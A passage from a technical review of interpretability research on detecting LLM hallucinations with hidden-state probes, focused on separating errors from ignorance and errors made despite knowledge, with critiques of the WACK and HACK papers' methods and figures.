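Jiang and colleagues traced much of the damage in the model's late layers to MLPs, which lowered the correct answer's probability and raised the wrong one's. Yu and colleagues had attributed it to upper-layer attention. The two results may be compatible, because Yu and colleagues reported MLP effects only at the subject's last token and attention effects only at the prompt's last token. Their test therefore could not have detected the suppression that Jiang and colleagues found in late MLPs at the prompt's last token.

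Jiang and colleagues also trained a detector on the curves. It used only the probability of the model's own output token at each layer, so it did not need the correct answer. With both lenses combined, its accuracy was 88% on Llama-2-7B-chat and between 82% and 88% across four models. Some of this accuracy may come from errors that are easy to spot. The team sorted about 200 errors by hand, and only a little over half named a wrong entity. The rest were expressions of uncertainty, like the Barrow reply, or irrelevant text.

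The detector was not tested on errors from ignorance. It might well catch some, since a model with no fact to recall should lack the late jump that marks successful recall, just as it does in errors made despite knowledge. The detector would be more likely to fail on wrong answers that a strong association produces through the normal recall steps, because those could show the same jump as a correct answer. An ordinary probe reads one layer and cannot measure the curve across layers, so it would need some trace of a failed recall to persist in that layer.

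### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of familiarity with the subject itself. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called features, tend to have a recognisable meaning. In two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama-3.1-8B, they compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown entities, then picked the features that best separated the two groups across basketball players, films, songs and cities.

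In the smaller Gemma model, one feature is active on "Michael Jordan", and another is active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best features were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, where Geva and colleagues had found the enriched subject.

Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing the feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The interventions were also large, at about twice the size of the hidden state.

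The features also affect recall. Heads, the separate units that make up attention, normally attend more to known entities when extracting their attributes. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the entity was known. The familiarity signal may therefore help control extraction as well as refusal, so forcing it to "unknown" could block access to a fact the model holds.

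Researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features that promote refusal are active by default, and features for known entities or answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responded that it had no record of such a person. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, it named a sport.

The mechanism can fail when the subject is familiar but the fact is not available. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. The researchers examined only a few prompts and needed strong interventions. Activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan,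 so these features explain only part of the behaviour.

The Karpathy answer does not show whether the model knew of a paper he had written. The model could have erred despite knowing of it or, as in Gemma-2-9B's answer about Roy Keane, because it lacked a fact about a familiar person. A familiarity signal would look much the same in both cases.

Suppose a detector uses such a signal, a known-entity feature that is active on 90% of correct answers but only 20% of errors from ignorance, and treats its absence as a sign of error. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.85. Errors made despite knowledge usually involve subjects the model knows. If the feature is active on 90% of those errors too, the AUROC falls to 0.5. It is also 0.5 for errors from ignorance about equally familiar people, so the signal distinguishes familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones more than it distinguishes ignorance from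 errors made despite knowledge.

Low familiarity does not prove ignorance either. Calderon and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled only 63% of the facts it had encoded from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, compared with 85% from popular ones. A familiarity probe could therefore catch some failed retrievals of obscure facts. It may catch fewer errors in a chat model that already declines questions about unfamiliar names, because a larger share of the remaining wrong answers would concern familiar subjects.

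Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that is more directly related to the answer. They searched the 2-billion-parameter chat version of an earlier Gemma model for features that differed between correct and wrong answers, excluding refusals. They used the hidden state just before the answer began. The best feature reached an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements that information was missing, such as one saying that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It seems to represent something closer to "unknown" in general than to an unknown person. The team did not sort the errors by cause, so it is unclear whether the feature also responds when the model holds the fact.

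It is uncertain how well such features carry over to new data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested features in Gemma 2 that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The features transferred inconsistently between datasets. Ordinary probes on the hidden states outperformed them on the kind of data the probes were trained on, but the probes' results on other datasets also varied widely. Answerability differs from familiarity, but the result is a reason not to assume that a feature selected on four types of entity works everywhere.

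### Predicting errors from the question

A probe can also use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, tested this with Llama-2-7B on 15 tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. They labelled the model's outputs with three automatic measures, kept only the outputs on which the measures agreed, and trained a small nonlinear network to predict the label. Its average accuracy was 84%. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately was of little use, because it nearly always answered yes.

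In a separate test, the network distinguished with 80% accuracy between requests about BBC news from 2020, which was probably in the model's training data, and requests about news from 2024, which could not have been. This suggests that the network detected a signal of missing information, but it may have relied partly on the different people and events in each year's headlines. Ji and colleagues matched the two groups for length and overall meaning, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

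Their other results raise doubts about how much of the signal reflects the model's own knowledge. When Ji and colleagues used hidden states from Mistral-7B to predict Llama-2's errors, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 73.1% on translation and only from 82.6% to 81.0% on question answering. They point to the two models' similar design and training data. Another explanation is that some questions are hard for most models, and a probe can recognise them without information about what a particular model knows. Transfer between tasks was weak. A network trained on question answering was 65% accurate on translation, and one trained on translation was 38% accurate on question answering.

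Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested the second explanation directly in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They gave each question to a 22.7-million-parameter sentence encoder, a small network that summarises the meaning of text. They used its output alone to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly, and compared these predictions with those of a probe on Llama's hidden states. To remove two other shortcuts, they tested on subject areas absent from the training data and left out questions with only two possible answers.

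| Test questions | AUROC from the sentence encoder | AUROC from Llama's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, without two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |

On the original ParaRel, the encoder came within 0.06 of the probe even though it had no access to Llama. Both scores fell on new subject areas, but the gap doubled to about 0.13. Llama's hidden states do contain information about its chance of answering correctly, but less than the original scores suggest. Yu and colleagues also took their prompts from ParaRel, so a detector trained on those errors could score well by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

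Other work supports a signal that generalizes beyond a single dataset. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions in three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other factual datasets and did better than the models' stated confidence. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports a linear signal of whether the model will recall a fact, which persists when the surrounding text changes. The signal appears only in models above a certain size, and beyond that it does not grow in proportion to size. Neither result shows that the signal works equally well for errors from ignorance and errors made despite knowledge.

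Some of these signals are too coarse to catch a single failed retrieval. The probe in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) uses only the name of a subject, such as Napoleon, to estimate the model's average accuracy on questions about it. It gives every question about Napoleon the same score, so it cannot identify which ones the model will get wrong.

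A question-level probe can be more specific. But in the six-answer test, HK+ errors and correct answers both come from questions whose answers the model knows, so recognising hard questions would do little to help the probe detect HK+ errors. It would have to detect the effect of the changed prompt.

A probe that reads only the question may also be applied too early when a model reasons before it answers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on the question predicted the success of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with an AUROC of only 0.64 when the model reasoned at length. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 on the same task, so the hidden state held some information that the linear probe missed. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest another difficulty for factual questions. If reasoning can recover a fact that the model could not recall directly, the hidden state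 at the end of the question may not yet determine whether the answer will be right.

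## Probes trained to tell ignorance from error, October 2024 to 2025

Research on factual recall gives reason to expect that a missing fact and a failed retrieval leave different traces in a model's hidden states. Testing this requires both kinds of error from the same model on the same type of question. Simhi and colleagues used the six-answer test to collect such errors for *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, then trained linear probes to tell HK− errors, HK+ errors and correct answers apart. The probes did better than chance, by a margin that depended on the prompt that had caused the HK+ errors.

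### Prompts that make a model miss what it knows

Simhi and colleagues call their labelling method WACK, short for Wrong Answer despite having Correct Knowledge. They changed prompts in four ways to produce HK+ errors.

The harshest setting, snowballing, puts three example questions with false answers before the real question, such as that World War II ended in 1939 or that Jane Austen wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. This imitates a conversation in which the user or the model has already made mistakes. When the question is which holiday the United States celebrates on the first Monday in September, Gemma-2-9B outputs Labor Day after three correct examples but Independence Day after three false ones.

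The other three are milder. The Alice-Bob prompt is a story, with deliberate misspellings, about two students taking a hard test. Bob, the weaker student, answers the questions and needs only half marks to pass. Persona prompts are requests for help written in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother or a bartender. Truthful prompts are instructions to the model to be accurate.

Snowballing made the three models miss 11% to 18% of the TriviaQA questions they knew and 16% to 24% of the Natural Questions they knew. Each of the milder prompts made them miss 4% to 6% on TriviaQA and 8% to 14% on Natural Questions. The milder prompts may cause some of these errors, even when they request accuracy, because they contain only one solved example, while the six-answer test uses three.

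Results from an extra prompt meant to reduce errors also support the labels. The prompt corrected 8% to 26% of HK+ errors, depending on the model and setting, but at most 3.4% of HK− errors. Part of this gap follows from the definition of an HK+ error as one that some other prompt avoids. In *HACK*, the October 2025 follow-up, Simhi and colleagues found that steering, which shifts the model's activations towards those of correct answers, also corrected a larger share of HK+ errors than of HK− errors.

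### Three-way classification

Simhi and colleagues ran the main experiment on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using the set-up described earlier. Each class had up to 1,000 examples, with 70% used for training, and the results are averages over three random seeds. In all three classes, the same kind of prompt preceded the question.

A linear classifier for three classes typically computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Simhi and colleagues report an accuracy of 60% to 70% under snowballing and about 50% under the milder prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. Using five false examples instead of three made little difference. Using the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP parts gave similar results, with somewhat lower accuracy.

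An appendix reports a test without the correct answers, in which the classifier separates only HK+ from HK− errors and chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy sometimes came close to 80% under snowballing and was lower, but still above chance, under the milder prompts.

These scores are moderate. A classifier with 80% accuracy assigns one error in five to the wrong cause, even with half-known facts already removed from the set. A system that used it to decide between looking a fact up and asking the model again would often choose the wrong remedy.

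### What the milder prompts changed

The paper's first version, from October 2024, used only snowballing and Alice-Bob, and most of its results came from snowballing. It concluded that models represent the two kinds of error differently. Under one heading, it made the stronger claim that models can distinguish them. The experiment does not show this, because the probe separated the errors, and a probe can extract information that the model itself does not use, as Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate with their example of the forecaster's uncle.

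The second version, from February 2025, added the truthful and persona prompts. It made the weaker claim that simple classifiers can distinguish the two kinds of error moderately well.

| | October 2024 version | February 2025 version | *HACK*, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | snowballing, Alice-Bob | snowballing, Alice-Bob, persona, truthful | Alice-Bob, persona, truthful, realistic |
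| Three-way accuracy | 60–70% with snowballing, lower with Alice-Bob | 60–70% with snowballing, about 50% with the others | no such test |
| HK+ against HK− | at least 70% with snowballing, middle layer | up to nearly 80% with snowballing, above chance with the others | no such test |
| Loss when an HK+ probe meets a new prompt | up to 10 points | about 5 points at layer 15 | under 5 points at layer 15 |

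The added prompts matter because snowballing errors may differ from other errors in a way that a probe can detect. A model that has just read three false answers may continue the pattern and give a fourth. On a question it knows, the pattern replaces the answer it would otherwise have given, which is a different process from failing to retrieve the answer. A probe that detects this imitation would separate snowballing errors from errors of ignorance well but be of little use on the errors that ordinary prompts cause. The drop to about 50% suggests that some of the original separation depended on snowballing.

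Sample size may explain part of the drop. With truthful prompts, the three models made 639 to 842 errors on the TriviaQA questions they knew, which leaves about 450 to 590 HK+ examples for training instead of 700. The smaller class also makes guessing more accurate. If the other two classes keep 1,000 examples each, always picking one of them is right 35% to 38% of the time, so the margin over guessing is 12 to 15 points rather than 17.

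### Transfer from one prompt to another

Simhi and colleagues tested one kind of transfer, between prompts that cause HK+ errors. They trained a probe to separate HK+ errors from correct answers under one prompt and tested it under another. In the first version, a probe trained on snowballing scored up to 10 points lower on Alice-Bob errors than a probe trained on them directly. In the second version, the gap was about 5 points at layer 15, and snowballing probes also worked on the persona and truthful prompts.

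*HACK* left out snowballing and added realistic prompts, such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?" At layer 15, the loss was under 5 points. Simhi and colleagues concluded that errors made despite knowledge (HK+) share an underlying mechanism regardless of the prompt.

The result makes it less likely that the probes detect only a quirk of a single prompt. It also avoids one problem with the three-way test, because HK+ errors and correct answers both come from questions the model knows. But a loss of 5 points can be substantial, because guessing is right 50% of the time here. For a probe with 70% accuracy, 5 points are a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

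The test questions may also have overlapped too much with the training questions. *HACK* compares the HK+ errors that different prompts cause in the same model, and finds that 29% to 47% of the questions missed under either of two prompts were missed under both. If the two prompts cause equally many errors, then 45% to 64% of the errors under one prompt recur under the other. *HACK* describes a random 70/30 split for each dataset, but doesn't mention keeping a question out of the training set for one prompt when it is in the test set for another. Without that step, roughly a third to nearly a half of the test errors would involve questions already labelled as errors in the probe's training data. Correct answers would repeat far less often, since the 1,000 examples come from a much larger pool.

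A linear probe could exploit this by partly memorising individual questions. The hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, and a flat boundary in that many dimensions can fit almost any labelling of 1,400 training points. Memorisation would raise the score on a new prompt but not on the original prompt, where the split keeps training and test questions apart. The true loss from changing the prompt may therefore exceed 5 points.

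The overlap suggests that some known questions are much more error-prone than others. If two prompts each made the model miss a random 5% of the questions it knew, only about 3% of the questions missed under either prompt would be missed under both. The actual overlap is about ten times that or more. The model probably knows the answers to the error-prone questions less well, even though it passed the six-answer test on them.

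Simhi and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden state before the model began its answer, and these probes could predict HK+ errors, which are those made despite knowledge. Probes trained on states after the answer worked less well at this earlier position. Some came close to 60% or 70% accuracy on TriviaQA, but they stayed near chance on Natural Questions. Some of the signal that predicts an error is therefore present before the model starts a wrong answer, and it differs from the signal at the answer itself.

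If HK+ errors cluster on facts the model knows only weakly, a detector trained on HK− errors might catch some of them. Complete ignorance is the extreme case of weak knowledge, so the detector could learn to recognise weak knowledge in general.

### Separable errors can still share a detector

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error* and *HACK* both report scores for HK+ probes tested on HK+ errors. In the main text and appendices, neither paper reports a probe trained on HK− errors and tested on HK+ errors, or the reverse, so both transfer cells in the table of four scores are empty. The steering experiment used a separate direction for each kind of error, so it does not show whether a direction learned from one kind would correct the other.

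The three-way result does not show that a detector trained on one kind of error would miss the other. A three-way classifier is trained on examples of both kinds and can use any difference between them. A detector trained only on HK− errors and correct answers will still catch an HK+ error if the error's hidden state falls on the same side of the boundary as the HK− errors, however much the two kinds differ in other respects.

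A toy model shows why three-way accuracy is not enough to tell which two classes are easiest to separate. Suppose the three classes form round clouds, evenly spaced along a line, with neighbouring centres 1.05 standard deviations apart. A classifier can then separate neighbouring classes with 70% accuracy and the two outer classes with 85%, but its three-way accuracy is 60% whichever class is in the middle.

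| Order along the line | Three-way accuracy | AUROC on HK+ errors, trained on HK+ | AUROC on HK+ errors, trained on HK− |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, HK+, HK− | 60% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| correct, HK−, HK+ | 60% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| HK+, correct, HK− | 60% | 0.77 | 0.23 |

In the first two rows, the detector trained on HK− errors transfers perfectly. In the third, it ranks most HK+ errors as safer than correct answers. All three arrangements are consistent with the first version's finding that, under snowballing, the classifier could separate any two of the classes with at least 70% accuracy. That minimum doesn't determine the angle between the two kinds of error. The scores for the individual pairs would be more informative, because in the toy model the distances between the three centres determine that angle.

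The arrangement in the first row is plausible if HK+ errors involve facts the model knows only weakly, which would place them between firm knowledge and ignorance. The third would be plausible if HK− errors differed from other answers mainly in having unfamiliar subjects, and the subjects of HK+ errors were at least as familiar as those of correct answers. The published accuracies do not support one arrangement over the other.

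### Familiar questions as a rival explanation

Much of the three-way classifier's accuracy may also come from recognising which questions the model can answer. Of the three classes, only HK− errors come from questions the model cannot answer. Suppose a classifier recognises known and unknown questions with accuracy p but has no information about whether an answer is wrong. It labels a share p of the HK− errors correctly. It has to guess between the other two classes, so it labels p/2 of each correctly, and its average accuracy across the three classes is 2p/3.

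If p is 75%, this gives 50%, the accuracy under the milder prompts. If p is 100%, it gives 67%, within the range for snowballing. A classifier could therefore reach typical three-way scores without detecting any error as an error.

Familiarity cannot fully explain the results, because probes also separated HK+ errors from correct answers at better than chance, and the model knows the answers to all of those questions. But it could account for most of the separation between HK+ and HK− errors. The two groups contain different questions as well as different kinds of error, which confounds what looks like the most direct test of ignorance against error. If hidden states mainly track recall, as Cheang and colleagues argue, they would differ between the two groups without indicating that either is false.

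A probe could also separate many HK− errors from HK+ errors by subject area alone, because a model's accuracy can differ greatly between areas. On ParaRel, Seo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B answered nearly all questions correctly in some areas and nearly none in others.

Incomplete answer keys cause a different problem. Daniel Bernoulli worked in more than one field, but the dataset accepts only "physics". If a model gave another correct field six times, the question would go in the HK− group even though the model knew the answer. Simhi and colleagues dropped Natural Questions items with more than one recorded answer, but this leaves in questions that have several correct answers when the dataset records only one.

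One control is to measure how much the hidden state improves on predictions made from the question text alone, as Seo and colleagues did with their sentence encoder. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used this control when predicting whether small models would answer correctly. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only the question's words, simple features such as its length, its subject area and its expected difficulty. The test set has 784 questions, including obscure ones about facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars.

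For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, probing the hidden state added 2.4 percentage points over the best of these classifiers. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the text classifier. Both differences are within the variation between test splits, so the probe provided little information beyond the question itself.

The result was very different for Llama-3.2-3B, whose hidden states added 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. The probe also kept most of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when Kazei applied it to another dataset without retraining. Size does not seem to explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained less than 2 points over its smaller sibling. Kazei points instead to a stage in Llama 3's later training in which the developers taught it to decline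 questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Simhi and colleagues used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not gone through that stage, so the gain of 21 to 25 points may not apply to their model.

Kazei's probes read the state before the answer begins, in models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, so the numbers do not apply to probes at the last answer token in models two to five times as large. The same control can be used there, however. A text-only classifier trained to separate HK+ from HK− questions would show how much of the near-80% accuracy comes from the questions. Matching the two groups by topic and by how well known their subjects are would reduce that contribution.

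## Detectors trained on errors the model did not make, 2023 to 2025

Collecting HK+ errors with the six-answer test requires running a model at least seven times on each question it knows, and the labels apply only to that model. Writing true and false answers in advance and running any model on them takes much less work. But Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on prepared statements, had already done worse on statements a model had generated. Later experiments measured this drop in performance more directly, and some tested whether another model's errors are a better substitute.

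### Edited errors and a model's own

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on errors introduced by editing text and on errors that Llama-2-13B made. They used three tasks in which the prompt supplies the facts: summarising a news article, continuing a conversation using a given piece of information, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. A hallucination here is any statement that the supplied text does not support, even if it is true. Annotators marked the unsupported words in the model's outputs.

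The edited summaries came from an existing dataset in which people had altered correct summaries to introduce mistakes. For the other two tasks, the team kept a human-written reply and changed the source. For example, the reply that Elvis was "one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century" became an error once the source described him as one of the least well-known.

The table below reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged outputs that contain an error with the share of erroneous outputs that the probe flags. F1 has no fixed chance level, so the table also includes the score for flagging outputs at random, at the rate that gives the highest F1.

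| Task | Model's errors, random flagging | Model's errors, trained on model's | Model's errors, trained on edited | Edited errors, trained on edited | Edited errors, trained on model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Conversation | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on edited errors scored 0.99 on edited errors but did no better than random flagging on the model's own errors. In conversation, it beat random flagging by only 0.04. The team matched the sizes of the two training sets for both tasks, so training size does not explain this. Transfer in the other direction was much better. Probes trained on the model's own errors scored 0.90 and 0.94 on edited errors, compared with 0.67 for flagging everything.

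Summaries were the exception, with a score of 0.17 in that direction. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have followed different rules for the two sets. The cut-off may also have lowered the score. Only 28% of the model's summaries contained an error, compared with half of the edited set, so a probe trained on the model's summaries may flag too few of the edited ones even if it ranks them reasonably well.

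Because the prompt contained the facts, none of these errors is an HK− error under the six-answer test. The experiment shows that edited errors can be a poor substitute for a model's own errors, but it does not separate errors according to the model's knowledge.

### True answers paired with plausible false ones

Simhi and colleagues made a similar comparison for factual questions in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error*. Their generic dataset pairs each question with its correct answer and a false one written by Mistral-7B. They prompted Mistral with the question, the correct answer and the label "Incorrect Answer:", then kept the next five tokens it generated unless they contained the correct answer. For example, one question was which instrument the band leader Count Basie mainly played. The correct answer was "Piano", and Mistral wrote "Trumpet" as the false one.

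They trained one probe, the generic one, on this set and another on the tested model's own HK+ errors and correct answers. Both had to separate HK+ errors from correct answers in the tested model. In both training sets, the same kind of misleading examples preceded the question. The generic probe was worse in all three models on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The papers plot the accuracies by layer without tabulating them, and describe the generic probes as effective to varying degrees. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues mention a further check with the same outcome.

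In the table of four scores, the model-specific probe is the one both trained and tested on HK+ errors, so one would expect it to outperform the probe trained on the generic set. The result is informative mainly because training on generic sets is common practice. A detector that does well on prepared answers may do much worse on the errors a model makes despite knowing the correct answer.

Some of what a probe learns from prepared statements carries over to a model's own answers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, a probe trained on simple statements classified TriviaQA answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B. It labelled 80% of them true, and 64% of those were correct. The probe is useful as a filter, but it let through at least 59% of the false answers, even if every answer it rejected was false.

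*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) offers a possible explanation. The paper also tests probes trained on prepared true and false statements on a model's own answers. It proposes that such probes track what the model treats as true while it is writing, which can differ from what is true. If so, a generic probe would fail to flag any wrong answer that the model treats as true at that moment, including one that contradicts a fact the model gives correctly under another prompt.

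### Detection before the answer

A generic dataset cannot train a detector that works before the answer begins. Each question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, and the hidden state at the question's last token is the same in both cases, so the probe would receive identical inputs with opposite labels. A model-specific dataset avoids this problem because each question has one label, based on whether the model goes on to answer it correctly.

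Simhi and colleagues therefore trained the generic probe on hidden states at the end of the answer and applied it at the end of the question. It predicted HK+ errors no better than chance, while probes trained at the question on the model's own outcomes did better than chance.

Much of this failure may come from the change of position, since model-specific probes moved in the same way also failed on Natural Questions. Some of them did better on TriviaQA, and that difference may be due to the training data.

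Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, obtained stronger early detection by changing the model's input. They inserted a few trainable vectors among the input tokens and trained them together with a linear probe, without changing the model's weights. They tested Qwen3 models of three sizes on trivia, school mathematics and medical questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model size and question type, this detector predicted errors better before the model answered than an ordinary linear probe detected them afterwards. But they did not sort the errors by whether the model knew the answer, so the detector could gain a lot by recognising questions the model had no answer to. Simhi and colleagues' test excludes that possibility.

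### How often two models make the same error

If two models failed on the same questions, labels from one would also work for the other. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between models with Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The sets of questions that two models knew had a similarity of about 0.8 on TriviaQA and about 0.6 on Natural Questions.

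The published figures for HK+ errors differ widely. The first version of *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error* gives 0.8 to 0.95 and calls the errors mostly similar. The second version gives 0.1 to 0.36, and *HACK* gives 0.09 to 0.16 and calls the errors highly divergent. The models had not changed, and both versions of the first paper list the same numbers of errors under the snowballing and Alice-Bob prompts, so the calculation must have changed.

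An example shows how much the result can depend on the choice of calculation. With the Alice-Bob prompt, Llama misses about 62 of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions it knows, and Gemma misses about 42. Suppose both models know the same 1,000 questions and share 17 misses.

| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same outcome, right or wrong | 930 / 1,000 | 0.93 |
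| Shared errors among questions that at least one model missed | 17 / 87 | 0.20 |
| Shared errors among all questions both models know | 17 / 1,000 | 0.02 |

The first version's figures are consistent with a count that includes questions both models answered correctly. This would also explain why that version found more similarity with Alice-Bob than with snowballing, since Alice-Bob causes fewer errors and so leaves more questions that both models answer correctly.

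*HACK* describes the last calculation in the table as the number of shared errors divided by the number of questions both models know the answer to. That calculation cannot produce the paper's figures for TriviaQA. It could give its highest result for Llama and Mistral with the Alice-Bob prompt. Llama made 978 errors, and both models know the answers to roughly 14,100 questions, so even if Mistral had repeated every one of Llama's errors, the result would be 0.07, below the lowest reported value of 0.09. On Natural Questions the same calculation could reach 0.16, but only if the errors overlapped completely. A footnote states that the union always contains at least a few hundred examples, which would be an odd remark if it contained more than 5,000. Simhi and colleagues most likely divided by the number of questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, which is the ordinary Jaccard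 measure.

On that reading, *HACK* implies that 17% to 28% of one model's HK+ errors recur in another model that knows the same facts, if both models make the same number of these errors. That is less than the overlap between two prompts given to the same model, but more than chance, since independent errors at these rates would give a Jaccard similarity of 0.02 to 0.07. Some facts seem easy for any model to get wrong, but most HK+ errors are specific to one model. The values in the second version may be higher because of snowballing, which *HACK* dropped, since snowballing causes more errors and therefore more overlap by chance.

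Low overlap matters most for detection before the answer, because the label depends on what this particular model is about to do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states are the best predictor of whether it will answer correctly. They trained probes to make this prediction from either the model's own hidden states or another model's states for the same question. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

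Across all the factual questions, probes on another model's states did about as well as probes on the model's own states in two of the three cases. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, so a probe could succeed by recognising questions that are hard for all the models. When Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on the model's own states did slightly better. On TriviaQA, their AUROC was higher by 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and by up to 0.08 at the best layer. They had no such advantage on mathematics problems.

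The advantage is statistically solid but of little practical use, because the averaged AUROC of the own-state probes on these questions was only about 0.50 to 0.57. The selection of questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because whatever its hidden states encode about the outside model's success predicts the wrong outcome on every question where one model succeeds and the other fails. Ashuach and colleagues did not apply the six-answer test, so the errors they studied include both those from ignorance and those made despite knowledge.

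### Another model's errors as training data

Finished answers are different because whether they are false does not depend on who wrote them. CH-Wang and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B's outputs through the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, trained probes on those models' hidden states, and found no significant difference in detection.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this more widely, with five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The detectors flag invented names, dates and similar details in long answers. They combine a probe with small trainable additions to the model's weights, which makes them more flexible than a linear probe. Each detector was trained on its own model's text and then tested on text from the other four. Its AUROC on the other models' text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's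 text.

In a cleaner comparison from the same paper, the reading model stays the same and only the source of the training text changes. A detector on Mistral-Small-24B did almost as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's text as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02. This is the best evidence that a detector can learn from errors its model did not make, as long as another model really made them.

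Larger models made better detectors, even for text they had not written. Mrykhin and Malykh found the same on TriviaQA with three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the one built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was typically the best whichever model had written the answer. One explanation is that the reading model compares the text with its stored knowledge, and larger models store more. The entity study also notes that its larger detectors had more trainable parameters, which could account for part of the effect.

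A detector does not always need to be a large model. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters read text from a larger Mistral model to find where hallucinations begin. It scored 0.242 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with at most 0.221 for detectors that used Mistral's own internal states. Both scores are low, and the paper does not present the result as a general rule.

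In all of these experiments, the probe reads hidden states from the same model it was trained on, and only the text comes from elsewhere. Applying a probe to another model's hidden states fails. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) mapped the hidden states of different models to a common size, trained a small network on one model's states and applied it to another's. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52. It rose to between 0.62 and 0.67 when the network's input described relations between tokens instead of the raw states, but a simple measure of how probable the text is scores about the same. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which detects errors by having a separate model read the text, likewise ties each probe to one reading model and one layer.

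A detector that does not use hidden states can transfer between models more easily. The detector in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) was trained on one model's responses and scored another's without further training. It beat the second model's own confidence in 17 of 18 transfers within a dataset. None of these experiments reports separate scores for HK+ and HK− errors, so the averages could hide a larger drop in performance on HK+ errors.

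### What changes between the two training sets

These results help narrow down why the generic probe did worse on HK+ errors. Simhi and colleagues describe the generic set as a mixture of errors from ignorance and errors made despite knowledge. Strictly, it contains neither, because Mistral wrote each false answer on request, with the correct answer in its context. The two training sets differ in several ways.

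| | Generic set | Model-specific set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | written by Mistral on request | given by the tested model |
| Right answers | copied from the dataset | given by the tested model |
| Questions | known and unknown to the tested model | known to the tested model |
| Cause of the wrong answers | an instruction to be wrong | a changed prompt, despite knowledge |
| Does the question help predict the label? | no | yes, if some questions are more error-prone |

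Who wrote the wrong answer probably matters least. The second version of *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error* notes that the generic set gave no advantage with Mistral, even though Mistral had written the set's wrong answers. The entity detector on Mistral-Small-24B also performed almost as well when it was trained on Llama's text. Whether the wrong answer came from an attempt to be right may matter more. On conversation and restaurant descriptions, replacing the model's errors with edited ones lowered the F1 of CH-Wang and colleagues' probes by 0.11 and 0.19, but this also changed the author from a model to a person.

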